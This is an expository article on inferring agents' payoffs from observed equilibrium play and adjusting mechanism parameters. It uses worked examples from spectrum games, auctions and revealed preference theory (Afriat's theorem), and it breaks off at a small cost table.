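# Inferring Preferences from Equilibrium Play and Tuning the Mechanism

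## The setting: hidden payoffs, observed equilibria and adjustable rules

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules, such as auction formats, taxes and voting procedures, so that people or firms pursuing their own interests reach a result that is good for the group. Much of the theory assumes that the designer either knows what the participants want or can ask them. In a harder version of the problem, neither is true. An observer watches agents play a series of games and can change some of the rules, but sees only the play they settle into and has no formula for their payoffs. The questions are how much the observer can learn about the agents' aims, and whether that is enough to adjust the rules until play reaches a good outcome. Most of the tools come from revealed preference theory, in which economists infer what buyers want from what they choose.

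### Games and equilibria

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players (or agents), the strategies open to each, and a payoff function for each. The payoff, or utility, is a number assigned to each possible result, and the agent acts to maximize it. It often represents money, but it can also represent winning or a feeling of guilt.

Take two radio firms that share a frequency band. Each can transmit at low or high power. If both stay low, each gets a payoff of 2. If one goes high while the other stays low, the loud firm gets 3 and drowns out the quiet one, which gets 0. If both go high, they interfere with each other and get 1 apiece. (These are the payoffs of the prisoners' dilemma, the best-known example in the field.)

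High power is better for each firm whatever the other does, since 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 0, so both choose high power. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. A firm that switched to low power by itself would fall from 1 to 0. Yet both firms would be better off if both used low power. The cause is an externality, the effect of one agent's action on another agent's utility. A firm that switches to high power while its neighbour uses low power gains 1 and reduces the neighbour's utility by 2, but it considers only its own gain. The social optimum is the set of strategies that maximises the sum of the agents' utilities. Here, that means both firms use low power, which gives a sum of 4, compared with 2 at the equilibrium.

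Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies, where each player picks one definite action. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would rather have switched. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions. A player who mixes tries to maximise expected utility, the average payoff weighted by the probabilities. If each player randomly shows heads half the time, neither can do better by changing strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game with simultaneous moves has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. Many games have several, and the theory alone does not predict which one an observer will see.

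### The designer's rules and the designer's target

A mechanism is the set of rules that turns the agents' actions into outcomes, including any charges or payments. The idea goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described participants sending messages and a fixed rule assigning an outcome to those messages, according to the Nobel Prize website's *Popular information*. In *Data-Driven Automated Mechanism Design using Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (2025, last revised September 2026), Snow and Krishnamurthy write the mechanism as a function o(a; φ) that takes everyone's actions a to an outcome. Agent i's utility is fᵢ(o(a; φ)). The mechanism parameter φ represents the numbers in the rules that the designer can change. In an election, for instance, the ballots are the actions, and φ might select between a popular vote and an electoral-college system, so the same ballots can elect different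 candidates.

In the radio game, a regulator can charge a fee t for high power. This lowers the payoffs from high power to 3 − t and 1 − t. Once t exceeds 1, low power is best for each firm whatever the other does, so the equilibrium moves to the social optimum. A regulator who doesn't know the payoffs would have to find a suitable fee without this calculation.

In general, Snow and Krishnamurthy look for a φ such that, whenever each agent's strategy maximises its own expected utility given the others' strategies, the strategies together also maximise the sum of the agents' expected utilities.

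Adding players' utilities requires a common unit, because standard game theory gives no meaning to comparisons between one player's utility number and another's, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Multiplying one firm's payoffs by ten leaves its behaviour unchanged in every game, but the social optimum may now favour that firm. Money can serve as the common unit if the designer is willing to count a dollar the same whoever holds it.

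The other is that the target changes with φ, because the charges are part of the utilities being summed. Suppose the regulator sets a charge on power so high that no firm could earn it back. Every firm goes silent, and since silence also maximises the sum of utilities net of the charge, this counts as a success under the definition. If the sum includes the revenue, the charges cancel and silence no longer maximises the total. Snow and Krishnamurthy allow a seller or auctioneer to count as one more agent, with revenue as its utility, but the designer has to choose to include one.

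### Who knows what

Their main example is a larger version of the radio game. Several communication firms share a band of spectrum, and each picks a transmission power. Firm i's utility is vᵢqᵢ − cᵢ, where qᵢ is its throughput (which depends on everyone's power), vᵢ is what a unit of throughput is worth to it, and cᵢ is what it pays under the regulator's congestion charge. Each firm knows its own vᵢ, but the regulator knows none of these values and never observes the firms' utilities. It sets φ, then observes the powers the firms choose, or how often they choose each one. Snow and Krishnamurthy see the same split of information in electricity markets, online advertising auctions and ride pricing.

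Besides changing φ, the regulator can hold φ fixed, impose a series of limits on what the firms may do, such as caps on power, and record the equilibrium under each. A known change like this, made to see how the agents respond, is called a probe. Formally, each limit is an inequality g(x) ≤ 0 on a firm's action x, where g is increasing in every component of x. A simple case is a budget in which each component has a price and the total may not exceed 1. After T probes, the data are T pairs, each containing the limits and the strategies the agents played under them. Almost any preferences could explain a single choice, so the designer learns about preferences from how choices change between limits. The designer then changes φ and repeats all the probes.

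Each observation counts as a separate one-shot game, in which agents choose without regard to later rounds. The main reason for this assumption is that repeated play could lead a regulator to credit a charge for low power that it did not cause. Two radio firms that expect to meet indefinitely can hold each other to low power by threatening to switch to high power forever after the first breach. More generally, by the folk theorem, players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others can force on them. The search for a good φ also depends on the assumption, because a given φ has to produce the same play whenever the designer tries it, and firms that looked ahead might behave differently today to influence tomorrow's charge.

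It is less obvious how agents would reach an equilibrium in a game they play only once. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each player is rational, knows its own payoff function and knows what strategies the others have chosen. Nobody has to know anyone else's payoffs, or even that the others are rational. The conditions are stronger if a mixed strategy represents other players' beliefs about what someone will do, instead of deliberate randomising. With three or more players, those beliefs must then be common knowledge, and the players must also start from a common prior. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the requirement to know the others' strategies implausibly strong and finds no general justification for Nash equilibrium in one-shot games with simultaneous moves.

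Snow and Krishnamurthy deal with this by letting the agents learn either before the designer arrives or within each stage. The firms react to one another's interference until their powers settle, and the designer records the settled pattern. The framework also permits agents who know each other's utilities completely. A "one-shot" game may therefore cover weeks of adjustment, provided that no firm in those weeks gives up profit now to change what its rivals do later. That is a strong assumption for a handful of firms that meet every day.

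### What the designer still assumes

The approach is nonparametric, meaning that the designer does not start from a utility formula with a few unknown numbers. For their main convergence result, Snow and Krishnamurthy still assume that each agent's utility is increasing and concave in its own action (each extra unit adds no more than the one before) and has three bounded derivatives in both the actions and φ.

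The assumption that utility is increasing conflicts with the paper's own spectrum example. If a firm's utility always rose with its power, the firm would transmit at the cap whatever the regulator charged. A charge can reduce power only if extra power eventually lowers utility. This happens in the spectrum simulation, where the value of throughput grows like the logarithm of power while the charge grows at least in proportion to power, so at a high enough charge more power leaves the firm worse off. The assumption is more natural when an action has several parts, such as power in each of several bands, because the firm can then use its whole allowance every time while the charge changes how it divides that allowance.

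If utility is strictly concave, an agent does better by playing the average of its mixed strategy for certain than by randomising, as long as the limits allow that average. Mixing is then hard to explain as exact maximisation. In the simulation, firms mix because they choose better actions more often but not always.

### Asking for valuations, or assuming a formula

The classical way to deal with hidden valuations is to ask participants to report them. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, each participant declares a value for every possible outcome, and the designer picks the outcome with the highest total declared value. Each participant then pays its externality, which the University of Bonn's *Algorithmic Game Theory* defines as the highest total value the others could have had without it, minus the total they get at the chosen outcome. If three firms bid 10, 7 and 3 for one licence,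 the first wins and pays 7, and the other two pay nothing. The winner pays 7 because the others could have had a total value of 7 without it, but get no value when it wins.

Under this rule, reporting truthfully is each participant's best strategy whatever the others report. Levin (2009), in *VCG Mechanisms*, proves this by showing that a participant's gain from a true report over a false one equals the whole group's gain. That gain cannot be negative, because the designer picks the best outcome for the group when the report is true. The proof assumes quasilinear utility, meaning that an agent's utility is its value for the outcome minus what it pays. This assumption is standard in treatments such as Brown University's *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism*. The proof also requires participants who will submit reports and a designer who is free to charge whatever the rule dictates. The spectrum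 regulator gets no reports and can adjust only the few numbers in φ. Other auctions require less information from bidders, who only say what they would buy at quoted prices. Snow and Krishnamurthy accept that these auctions also handle private valuations, but argue that their own approach handles more kinds of rules and can certify afterwards whether the social optimum was achievable.

A designer can also assume the formula and estimate its unknown parameters. Suppose the regulator knew how throughput depends on power, so that only the vᵢ were unknown. If a firm chooses a power level between zero and its cap, the value of a little more power must equal its cost. If power at that level adds throughput at a rate of 0.5 per unit and raises the bill by 2 per unit, then 0.5vᵢ = 2, so vᵢ = 4. One observation per firm is enough to calculate vᵢ. But the calculation gives a number even if the throughput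 formula is wrong, and the regulator can't detect the error from a single observation.

### Testing, recovering and steering

Without reports or a formula, the designer has three tasks that are easy to confuse. Testing means finding out whether any utilities would make the observed choices optimal or put them in equilibrium. Supplying such utilities is called rationalising the play. Recovering means working out which utilities the agents actually have, or at least narrowing the candidates. Steering means changing φ until play reaches the target.

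The term "inverse reinforcement learning" covers more than one of these. Snow and Krishnamurthy note that in machine learning it means recovering an agent's cost function from its behaviour, while the economists' counterpart begins by testing whether the agent is maximising anything. Snow and Krishnamurthy's own method tests for social optimality and adjusts the mechanism without trying to recover the true utilities. For each φ, it checks whether some utilities would make the observed strategies socially optimal under every probe. If none would, it measures how far the data are from passing and uses that number to choose the next φ.

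Data are consistent with social optimality if the observed strategies maximise the sum of some set of utilities, which need not be the agents' own. In the example of the two radio firms, both transmit at high power when there is no charge. If each firm is assigned an invented utility of 1 for high power and 0 for low, whatever the other does, then high power for both is an equilibrium and also the social optimum. An observer who saw only the actions could not rule out these utilities, although under their true payoffs the firms get only half of what they could have had. Extra probes do not always help. If each probe only lowers a cap on power, and both firms always transmit at the cap, then a utility that simply rises with a firm's own power fits every observation, and the interference between the firms never shows up in the data.

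## What equilibrium play can reveal about payoffs

The invented payoffs for the two radio firms fit their play as well as the true ones do, and many other payoffs would fit it too. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, study the feasible payoff set, which contains every payoff function under which the observed strategies form an equilibrium.

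### The feasible payoff set

Suppose two players, Row and Column, each choose from a short list of actions. Row's payoffs fill a matrix A, with a row for each of Row's actions and a column for each of Column's. If Column plays its actions with probabilities y, then Row's action i has the expected payoff (Ay)ᵢ, which is the average of the entries in row i weighted by those probabilities. Row's own probabilities are x, so its mix as a whole earns x·Ay. Row has no reason to deviate if

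x·Ay ≥ (Ay)ᵢ for every action i.

Column's payoff matrix B must satisfy the corresponding inequalities, and the feasible set contains every pair (A, B) that satisfies both groups of inequalities. (Barbara and colleagues work with losses instead of payoffs, which reverses the inequalities.) If the observer knows x and y, the only unknowns are the entries of A and B, which enter the inequalities linearly, so linear programming can search the set.

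Any two actions that Row plays with positive probability must have the same expected payoff, since otherwise Row would gain by dropping the worse one. An action that Row never plays can have the same expected payoff or any lower one. Mixed play is therefore much more informative than pure play. Barbara and colleagues give an example in which Column always plays Left. If Row always plays Bottom, the observer learns that Bottom's payoff against Left is at least as high as Top's. If Row plays Top even once in a million games, the two payoffs must be equal. These two patterns are hard to tell apart, which is a problem when the observer has to estimate the strategies from a sample.

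In the radio game without a charge, both firms always transmit at high power. Each firm has four unknown payoffs, and its play reveals only one inequality: when the rival uses high power, the firm's payoff from high power is at least as large as its payoff from low power. The observer learns nothing about what the firm would prefer if the rival used low power.

Some payoffs remain consistent with equilibrium play however often the observer watches the same game. A matrix of zeros is one example, because an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes never gains by deviating. Any positive rescaling of the true payoffs is also consistent. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) point out both problems in *Inverse Game Theory*. A third source of ambiguity gets less attention but is worse for a designer who cares about welfare.

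### Why play does not identify welfare

Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except agent i, and p(a₋ᵢ) for the probability of those actions. In a Nash equilibrium, agent i is willing to play aᵢ if, for every alternative aᵢ′,

Σ p(a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ),

where the sums run over everything the others might do. Now add to uᵢ any term h(a₋ᵢ) that depends only on the others' actions. Both sides rise by Σ p(a₋ᵢ) h(a₋ᵢ), and the inequality holds exactly when it held before. The agent may care a great deal about h, but it can do nothing about it, so h has no influence on what it chooses.

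The radio firms' payoffs can be written as 2, plus 1 if the firm itself is loud, minus 2 if its rival is loud. The last term is the whole externality, and it depends only on the rival's choice. Removing it leaves the invented payoffs with 2 added to each: 2 for a quiet firm and 3 for a loud one. Each firm still makes the same choice as before under every fee on high power and every cap, but the social optimum changes from both firms being quiet to both being loud. Before the fee is counted, a fee above 1 raises the firms' total from 2 to 4 under the true payoffs but lowers it from 6 to 4 under the altered ones. The regulator would see both firms switch to low power in either case and couldn't tell whether the fee had helped them.

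Terms of this kind can make any outcome the social optimum. For example, to make the optimum the outcome in which firm 1 is quiet and firm 2 is loud, we can give firm 1 a bonus of 100 whenever firm 2 is loud and firm 2 a bonus of 100 whenever firm 1 is quiet. Neither firm's power affects its own bonus, so both behave as before, but the chosen outcome now has by far the highest total payoff.

More observations of the same sort won't help. The regulator needs either an assumption that limits how one agent's actions affect another's utility, or a choice in which an agent can influence what its rival does. For instance, it could let each firm pay for its neighbour's silence. A firm would pay up to 2 under the true payoffs and nothing under the altered ones.

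### How a known tax narrows the set

Changing the mechanism can still reveal a lot about the part of utility that does affect choices. Suppose Row chooses between Top and Bottom while Column chooses between Left and Right. Row's payoff from Top is 3 higher than from Bottom if Column plays Left, and 1 lower if Column plays Right. Column prefers Right if Row plays Top, and Left if Row plays Bottom. For any pair of pure strategies, one of the players wants to switch, as in matching pennies, so the only equilibrium is mixed.

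Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row mixes only if Top and Bottom have the same expected payoff, which requires 3q − (1 − q) = 0, or q = 1/4. We therefore learn about Row's payoffs from Column's mix rather than Row's own.

The designer now charges Row a fee of 1 for playing Top. Top's advantage falls to 2 against Left and −2 against Right. Row is therefore indifferent when 2q − 2(1 − q) = 0, so q, Column's probability of playing Left, rises to 1/2.

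An observer who sees only the tax and the two mixes can work backwards. Let d_L and d_R be Top's unknown advantages over Bottom against Left and Right before tax. The observations give two equations:

¼d_L + ¾d_R = 0
½d_L + ½d_R = 1

The first equation alone gives d_L = −3d_R, which leaves a line of candidates, including zero payoffs and payoffs with both signs reversed. Substituting d_L = −3d_R into the second equation gives −3d_R + d_R = 2, so d_R = −1 and d_L = 3. The tax also fixes the scale, since the 1 on the right-hand side is money and the answers are therefore in units of money.

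The tax has to fall on Row. If Column paid a tax on Left instead, Row's mix would change while Column's stayed at 1/4, and the observer would learn about Column's payoffs but nothing new about Row's. If Column has more than two actions, each of them adds an unknown difference, so the observer needs at least as many different mixes by Column as Column has actions.

The calculation assumes that each unit of tax paid lowers Row's utility by one unit and that the underlying payoffs stay the same. A further tax can test this. At a tax of t, the recovered numbers imply q = (1 + t)/4, so Column should play Left three-quarters of the time when the tax is 2. If Column played Left nine times in ten, the observer would have to doubt either the form of the utility or the assumption of equilibrium.

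Play also has to stay mixed. At a tax above 3, Row never plays Top, Column always plays Left, and the observer learns only that d_L is no greater than the tax. Even with mixed play, the equations can magnify errors in the recorded mixes. If the observer had recorded the first mix as 0.30 instead of 0.25, the same steps would have given 3.5 and −1.5.

Even perfect data would recover only the difference between Row's payoffs from Top and Bottom in each column. Bottom might give Row 0 in both columns, or 100 against Left and 0 against Right. As long as the differences were the same, Row would behave identically in both cases, but the outcome with the highest total utility for the two players could differ.

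### Reading values from bids

The tax added a price to the original game, which had none. Auctions already have prices, and an observer who knows the rules can infer the bidders' values from ordinary bids without any experiment.

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose n bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, and each knows only its own value. The winner's utility is its value minus its bid, and the losers' utility is zero. Let G(b) be the share of bids below b and g(b) the density of bids at b. A bidder with value v that bids b beats all n − 1 rivals with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so its expected utility is (v − b)G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.

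A slightly higher bid wins more often but leaves less profit from each win. At the best bid the two effects cancel:

(v − b)(n − 1)G(b)ⁿ⁻²g(b) = G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing both sides by (n − 1)G(b)ⁿ⁻²g(b) and rearranging gives

v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1)g(b)).

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the bids and the number of bidders. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000) showed in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* that these data identify the distribution of private values without any assumption about its mathematical form.

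To check the formula, suppose two bidders submit bids spread uniformly between 0 and 0.5. Then G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, so v = b + 2b/2 = 2b. A bid of 0.3 implies a value of 0.6. That bidder wins 60% of the time and gains 0.3 when it does, for an expected gain of 0.18. If it bid 0.2 or 0.4 instead, its expected gain would be only 0.16. The implied values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and each bidder bids half its value.

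The value we infer from a bid depends on the number of bidders as well as the rules. If the same bids came from auctions with three bidders, the formula would be v = 1.5b, and a bid of 0.3 would imply a value of 0.45, because bidders bid closer to their values when they face more competition.

The formula appears to avoid the problem of hidden externalities only because the model assumes that losing is worth zero whoever wins. Suppose a firm would gain 1 from a licence and would lose 5 if its rival got it. Winning is then worth 6 more to the firm than losing, so it bids as if its value were 6. If its rival is in the same position, selling the licence reduces the firms' combined utility by 4 before payments, but the values recovered from their bids imply a gain of 6. The regulator can correctly infer from the bids what each firm would pay to win, but not whether it should have sold the licence.

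### When the observer does not know the rules

In many real negotiations nobody can write down the rules, let alone solve for the equilibrium. *A Mechanism Design Approach to Identification and Estimation* (Larsen and Zhang, 2016; last revised January 2026) shows that an observer can often infer payoffs without doing either. From an agent's point of view, each available action a gives a probability P(a) of getting the good and an expected payment T(a). The agent behaves as if it were choosing from a menu of such pairs, and its expected utility is vP(a) − T(a).

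Suppose the menu offers a 20% chance of the good for an expected payment of 0.02, a 50% chance for 0.14 and an 80% chance for 0.41. A buyer who picks the middle option pays 0.12 more than for the first option to gain 30 percentage points, so it must value the good at 0.12/0.30 = 0.4 or more. It declines to pay another 0.27 for the next 30 points, so it values the good at 0.27/0.30 = 0.9 or less. If the menu is smooth and buyers with different values choose different actions, these bounds converge to a single value, v = T′(a)/P′(a), the marginal price of probability at the chosen action. In a first-price auction, P(b) is G(b)ⁿ⁻¹ and T(b) is bG(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so T′(b)/P′(b) is the formula of Guerre and colleagues.

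The observer can estimate the menu by averaging outcomes and payments over many plays of the same game. This requires risk-neutral agents with independent private values. More awkwardly, the agents must play the same equilibrium every time, or at least one that varies only with features the observer can see, though the game may have many equilibria. Using the rules still helps when they are known. In Larsen and Zhang's simulations of first-price auctions, the older formula clearly beats their own estimator, and they recommend it for that setting.

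Often the observer sees only part of what an agent did, such as an opening offer. In that case, Larsen and Zhang's method can use any variable that is related to that agent's action but independent of the other agents' actions. In one of their examples, taken from historical records, Spanish rescue parties bargained with North African pirates over captives. The money that a captive's family had raised probably affected what the rescuers would pay, but the pirates didn't know the amount. Averages based on such a variable combine several actions and make the menu look less favourable than it was, so in general they give only a lower bound on the agent's utility. If the variable moves one-for-one with the agent's value, the exact formula applies again.

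Larsen and Zhang (2018), an earlier version of the paper, applied the method to wholesale used-car auctions, where the seller sets a secret reserve price and bargains with the top bidder if the highest bid falls short of it. This game has multiple equilibria and no full theoretical solution. They estimated that it loses only a little compared with an arrangement that always gives the car to whoever values it most, and that it produces more trade and more total surplus than the mechanisms that would be best for the seller alone or the buyer alone. *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information* (2022) again infers a seller's value from the slope of the menu at the seller's chosen reserve price. The efficiency finding is a claim about welfare drawn from behaviour, and it depends on the assumption that people care only about whether they get the car and what they pay. That assumption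 seems reasonable for used cars but would be much less so for spectrum, where one firm's transmissions interfere with another's.

### Testing whether the recovered values make sense

A menu can also contradict the model. If the middle option above cost 0.30 instead of 0.14, a buyer would need a value of at least 0.93 to prefer it to the smaller option and at most 0.37 to prefer it to the larger one, so nobody should choose it. In general, the price per unit of extra winning probability has to rise along the menu, so that agents who choose a higher chance of winning turn out to have higher values.

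Bids can break this rule. Suppose that in two-bidder auctions, 40% of bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the other 60% are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5. A bid of 0.39 then implies a value of 0.78, while a bid of 0.41 implies a value of about 0.49. If the model is right, the bidder at 0.39 is making an obvious mistake, because bidding 0.5 would win every time and nearly double its expected gain.

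Hsu, Li and colleagues (2026) turn this into a statistical test in *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information*. They prove that when agents' actions are independent and follow the same distribution, a symmetric equilibrium in which higher types take higher actions can explain them if and only if T′/P′ rises with the action. (A type is an agent's private information, such as its value or cost.) For auctions, the test divides the range of bids into intervals of equal width and checks whether the lower interval in any pair has the higher average implied value, which would violate this condition. It repeats this with finer and finer divisions, and resamples whole auctions to estimate how large a violation could arise by chance.

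In some games, any pattern of play passes the test. One example is a contest in which each player's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total effort. Extra effort adds less and less to that chance, so if effort has a constant or rising marginal cost, greater effort always implies a higher value for the prize. Hsu and colleagues find the same for contributions to a public good with diminishing benefits, and, under their conditions on demand, for competition between producers whose costs are linear or convex.

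The test can also miss real violations. In simulated two-bidder auctions with a mild violation, it rejected the model about 10% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate, even with 500 auctions. With a severe violation, it rejected the model in about 95% of simulations with 250 auctions.

Hsu and colleagues also tried the test on road-paving contracts. In California, where there was no evidence of collusion from 1999 to 2008, they found nothing suspicious. In Sweden, they used contracts from 1997 to 2000, when a cartel was operating. For auctions with five bidders, the p-values were about 0.04 before adjusting for the area of road and between 0.08 and 0.09 after. A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a violation at least this large. They take this as evidence against competitive bidding, but it is fairly weak because the Swedish sample contains only 67 such auctions and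 they report results for eleven overlapping groups of auctions.

Finland also had a cartel in the period studied, and there the test found no strong evidence against the model. This result matters more for anyone hoping to use the formula safely, because earlier work on the same contracts had found that the cartel distorted bids more in Finland than in Sweden. Bids can pass the test even when bidders aren't competing, and the values calculated from those bids are then not the bidders' true values. A rejection is also hard to interpret, because it could be caused by collusion, correlated values, differences between bidders or plain mistakes.

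### Choosing one payoff from the set

Outside auctions, the observer usually ends up with many feasible payoffs. Barbara and colleagues recommend estimating the whole set and choosing from it only once the purpose is clear. Most other methods choose earlier, either by restricting the form of the payoffs or by adding a rule that picks one.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers consider only games in which a few parameters determine every payoff. In a congestion game, for example, drivers choose routes and each driver wants to minimize the total delay on the roads they use. With 10 roads and 50 drivers, 500 numbers give the delay on every road for every possible number of users, whereas a full payoff table would need an entry for every combination of routes. If the observer knows the structure, the equilibrium conditions become linear inequalities in these parameters, which a computer can solve efficiently.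 Observations from days with different road closures just add more inequalities. If the observer also has to work out the structure, such as who affects whom, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case.

The compact form assumes that a driver cares only about delays on the roads she uses. Since she can avoid a crowded road, her choices contain information about how much other people's traffic harms her. This assumption lets us estimate the part of the externality that the form allows for, which more data on play could not do without it. A driver who also suffers from traffic noise outside her house would choose the same routes, so the estimated total would leave out that loss.

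Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each agent's parameters to add up to 1, which excludes the zero payoffs and settles the scale. This isn't always enough. In graphical games, where each player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours in a network, the parameters can all be equal and still add up to 1, which makes the player indifferent between all outcomes. They suggest avoiding such solutions by choosing the non-negative parameters with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. But equal parameters have the greatest entropy, so this rule would select the solution it was meant to exclude. Their other suggestion, to build in prior knowledge about the payoffs, is more promising when such knowledge is available.

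Another rule is to choose a payoff well inside the set. *Inverse Game Theory* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the incenter, roughly the point farthest from the set's boundaries. A payoff near a boundary might stop fitting if the data changed slightly, while a central one is less likely to. The approach works with any number of players, and the paper tests it on price competition and traffic networks, among other games. A central payoff may still be wrong, because the agents' real payoffs may lie near a boundary.

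Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, also use maximum entropy, but they apply it to behaviour instead of payoffs. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features, such as travel time and tolls, with unknown weights. An agent's regret is what it could gain by systematically replacing one action with another. Waugh and colleagues require that, for every possible set of weights, the predicted behaviour has no more regret than the observed behaviour. Of the many predictions that satisfy this requirement, they choose the one with the greatest entropy because it assumes as little as possible beyond the requirement. This prediction also has the smallest worst-case error, measured by log-loss, across all behaviour that the requirement allows.

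With some further assumptions, the same method can predict play in a new game with the same features, such as a road network with a new link. This helps a designer who wants to know how agents will respond to a change in the rules, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the response is good. The calculation produces a separate set of numbers for each possible deviation. These numbers can serve as utility weights, but they are used to support the prediction and do not estimate how much each agent gains.

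A different assumption about behaviour can make payoffs easier to recover. In a quantal response equilibrium, agents choose better actions more often but still play every action sometimes. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study a version for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player maximises its expected payoff plus a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. The probability of an action is then proportional to e^(η × expected payoff), where η measures how strongly the player responds to differences in payoff. Taking the ratio of two probabilities and then its logarithm gives

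expected payoff of Top − expected payoff of Bottom = (1/η) ln(probability of Top / probability of Bottom).

If Row plays Top three times as often as Bottom, Top's expected payoff is higher by ln 3/η, or about 1.1/η. From exact Nash play, the observer could infer only that the two expected payoffs were equal. Every action also has a positive probability here, so every comparison gives an equation, whereas under exact Nash play an unplayed action gives only an inequality.

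With m actions for one player and n for the other, there are m + n − 2 such equations. A payoff matrix has mn entries, so Liao and colleagues again assume that a smaller number of parameters determines them. Those parameters are unique exactly when there are as many independent equations as parameters, so a two-by-two game can identify at most two.

The scale of the recovered payoffs depends on the assumed value of η. Doubling every payoff and halving η produces the same play, so an observer who assumes η = 1 when it is really 2 will recover payoffs twice their true size. The zero-sum assumption matters even more, because it lets the observer detect terms in Row's payoff that depend only on Column's action. Such a term doesn't affect Row's choices, but in a zero-sum game it also enters Column's payoff with the opposite sign, so it affects what Column does. However, the assumption also means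 that the players' payoffs add up to zero at every outcome, so every outcome is a social optimum and a designer has nothing to improve.

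## Testing one agent's choices and constructing a utility from them

The methods for choosing among feasible payoffs all assume something about the form of the payoffs. Revealed preference theory requires weaker assumptions. If an agent makes several choices under limits that the observer knows, the observer can use the theory to test whether any reasonable utility explains them all and, if so, construct one. The basic version assumes a single agent whose utility depends only on its own choice, and an observer who records the choices without error.

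The agent chooses a bundle x, a list of non-negative quantities such as amounts of goods or a firm's power in each of several frequency bands. At observation t the prices are pₜ and the agent picks xₜ, which costs pₜ·xₜ (each quantity times its price, added up). The agent could have chosen any other bundle that cost no more. A utility rationalises the choice if none of those bundles has a higher utility than xₜ.

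The utility needs some restriction, because one that ranks all bundles equally would again fit any data. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, use a weak restriction, local non-satiation, which requires that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another the agent prefers. An agent who always wants more of everything meets this condition.

### Afriat's theorem

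If the agent picks x when y costs no more, it likes x at least as much as y. If y costs strictly less, the agent must like x better, because it could have bought y and used the leftover money to improve on it. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any cycle of these comparisons in which at least one is strict.

Cycles can involve more than two choices. Suppose three goods cost 2, 1 and 3, and the agent buys one unit of good 1. When they cost 3, 2 and 1, it buys one unit of good 2, and when they cost 1, 3 and 2, it buys one unit of good 3. It has now chosen good 1 over good 2, good 2 over good 3 and good 3 over good 1, each time paying 2 when the alternative cost 1. No two of these choices conflict, but the three together form a cycle. Dziewulski and colleagues note that comparing pairs of choices is enough only when there are two goods.

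Anyone who maximises a non-satiated utility satisfies GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the converse also holds. For a finite number of choices at linear prices, these statements are equivalent:

- Some locally non-satiated utility rationalises the choices.
- The choices satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0 such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of observations s and t. (These are the Afriat inequalities.)
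- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility rationalises the choices.

The number uₜ is the utility of the bundle xₜ, and λₜ is the marginal utility of money at that observation. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) credits this interpretation to Hal Varian. A concave, differentiable utility U satisfies the inequalities. It never rises above its tangents, so U(xₛ) ≤ U(xₜ) + ∇U(xₜ)·(xₛ − xₜ), where ∇U lists the marginal utility of each good. If the agent buys some of every good, the last unit of money must add the same utility whichever good it goes to, so ∇U(xₜ) = λₜpₜ. Substituting λₜpₜ for ∇U(xₜ) gives the inequality.

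In the other direction, any numbers that solve the inequalities give us a utility:

U(x) = minₜ {uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)}.

Each term is a plane that rises with the quantity of every good, so their minimum is increasing and concave. The inequalities ensure that U(xₜ) = uₜ. If a bundle x costs no more than xₜ at prices pₜ, the plane for observation t is no higher than uₜ at x, so U(x) ≤ uₜ and xₜ is an optimal choice.

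The harder step is to get from GARP to the numbers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives a short argument for data without exact ties in cost. Under GARP, there must be an observation at which the agent could afford none of the other chosen bundles. Otherwise we could keep moving from each choice to a cheaper alternative, and with finitely many observations we would eventually complete a cycle, which GARP rules out. We set that observation aside and solve the inequalities for the rest. Then we give its bundle a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities that cap it, and a λ large enough to satisfy the others, which is possible because this λ multiplies cost differences that are all positive.

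A computer can check either the inequalities or the cycles. With N observations, the inequalities form a linear program with 2N unknowns and about N² constraints. Solvers can't handle the strict condition λₜ > 0, but multiplying every u and λ by the same positive number preserves the inequalities, so we can require λₜ ≥ 1 instead. To look for cycles, Warshall's algorithm starts with a table of direct comparisons. For each observation k in turn, it records that i leads to j whenever i leads to k and k leads to j. GARP fails if i leads to j but xᵢ cost strictly less than xⱼ when the agent chose xⱼ. The algorithm takes about a million steps for a hundred observations.

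### A dataset that passes and one that fails

Take two goods and the bundles (4,1) and (1,4), which cost:

| Prices | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (1,4) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 6 | 9 |
| (2,1) | 9 | 6 |

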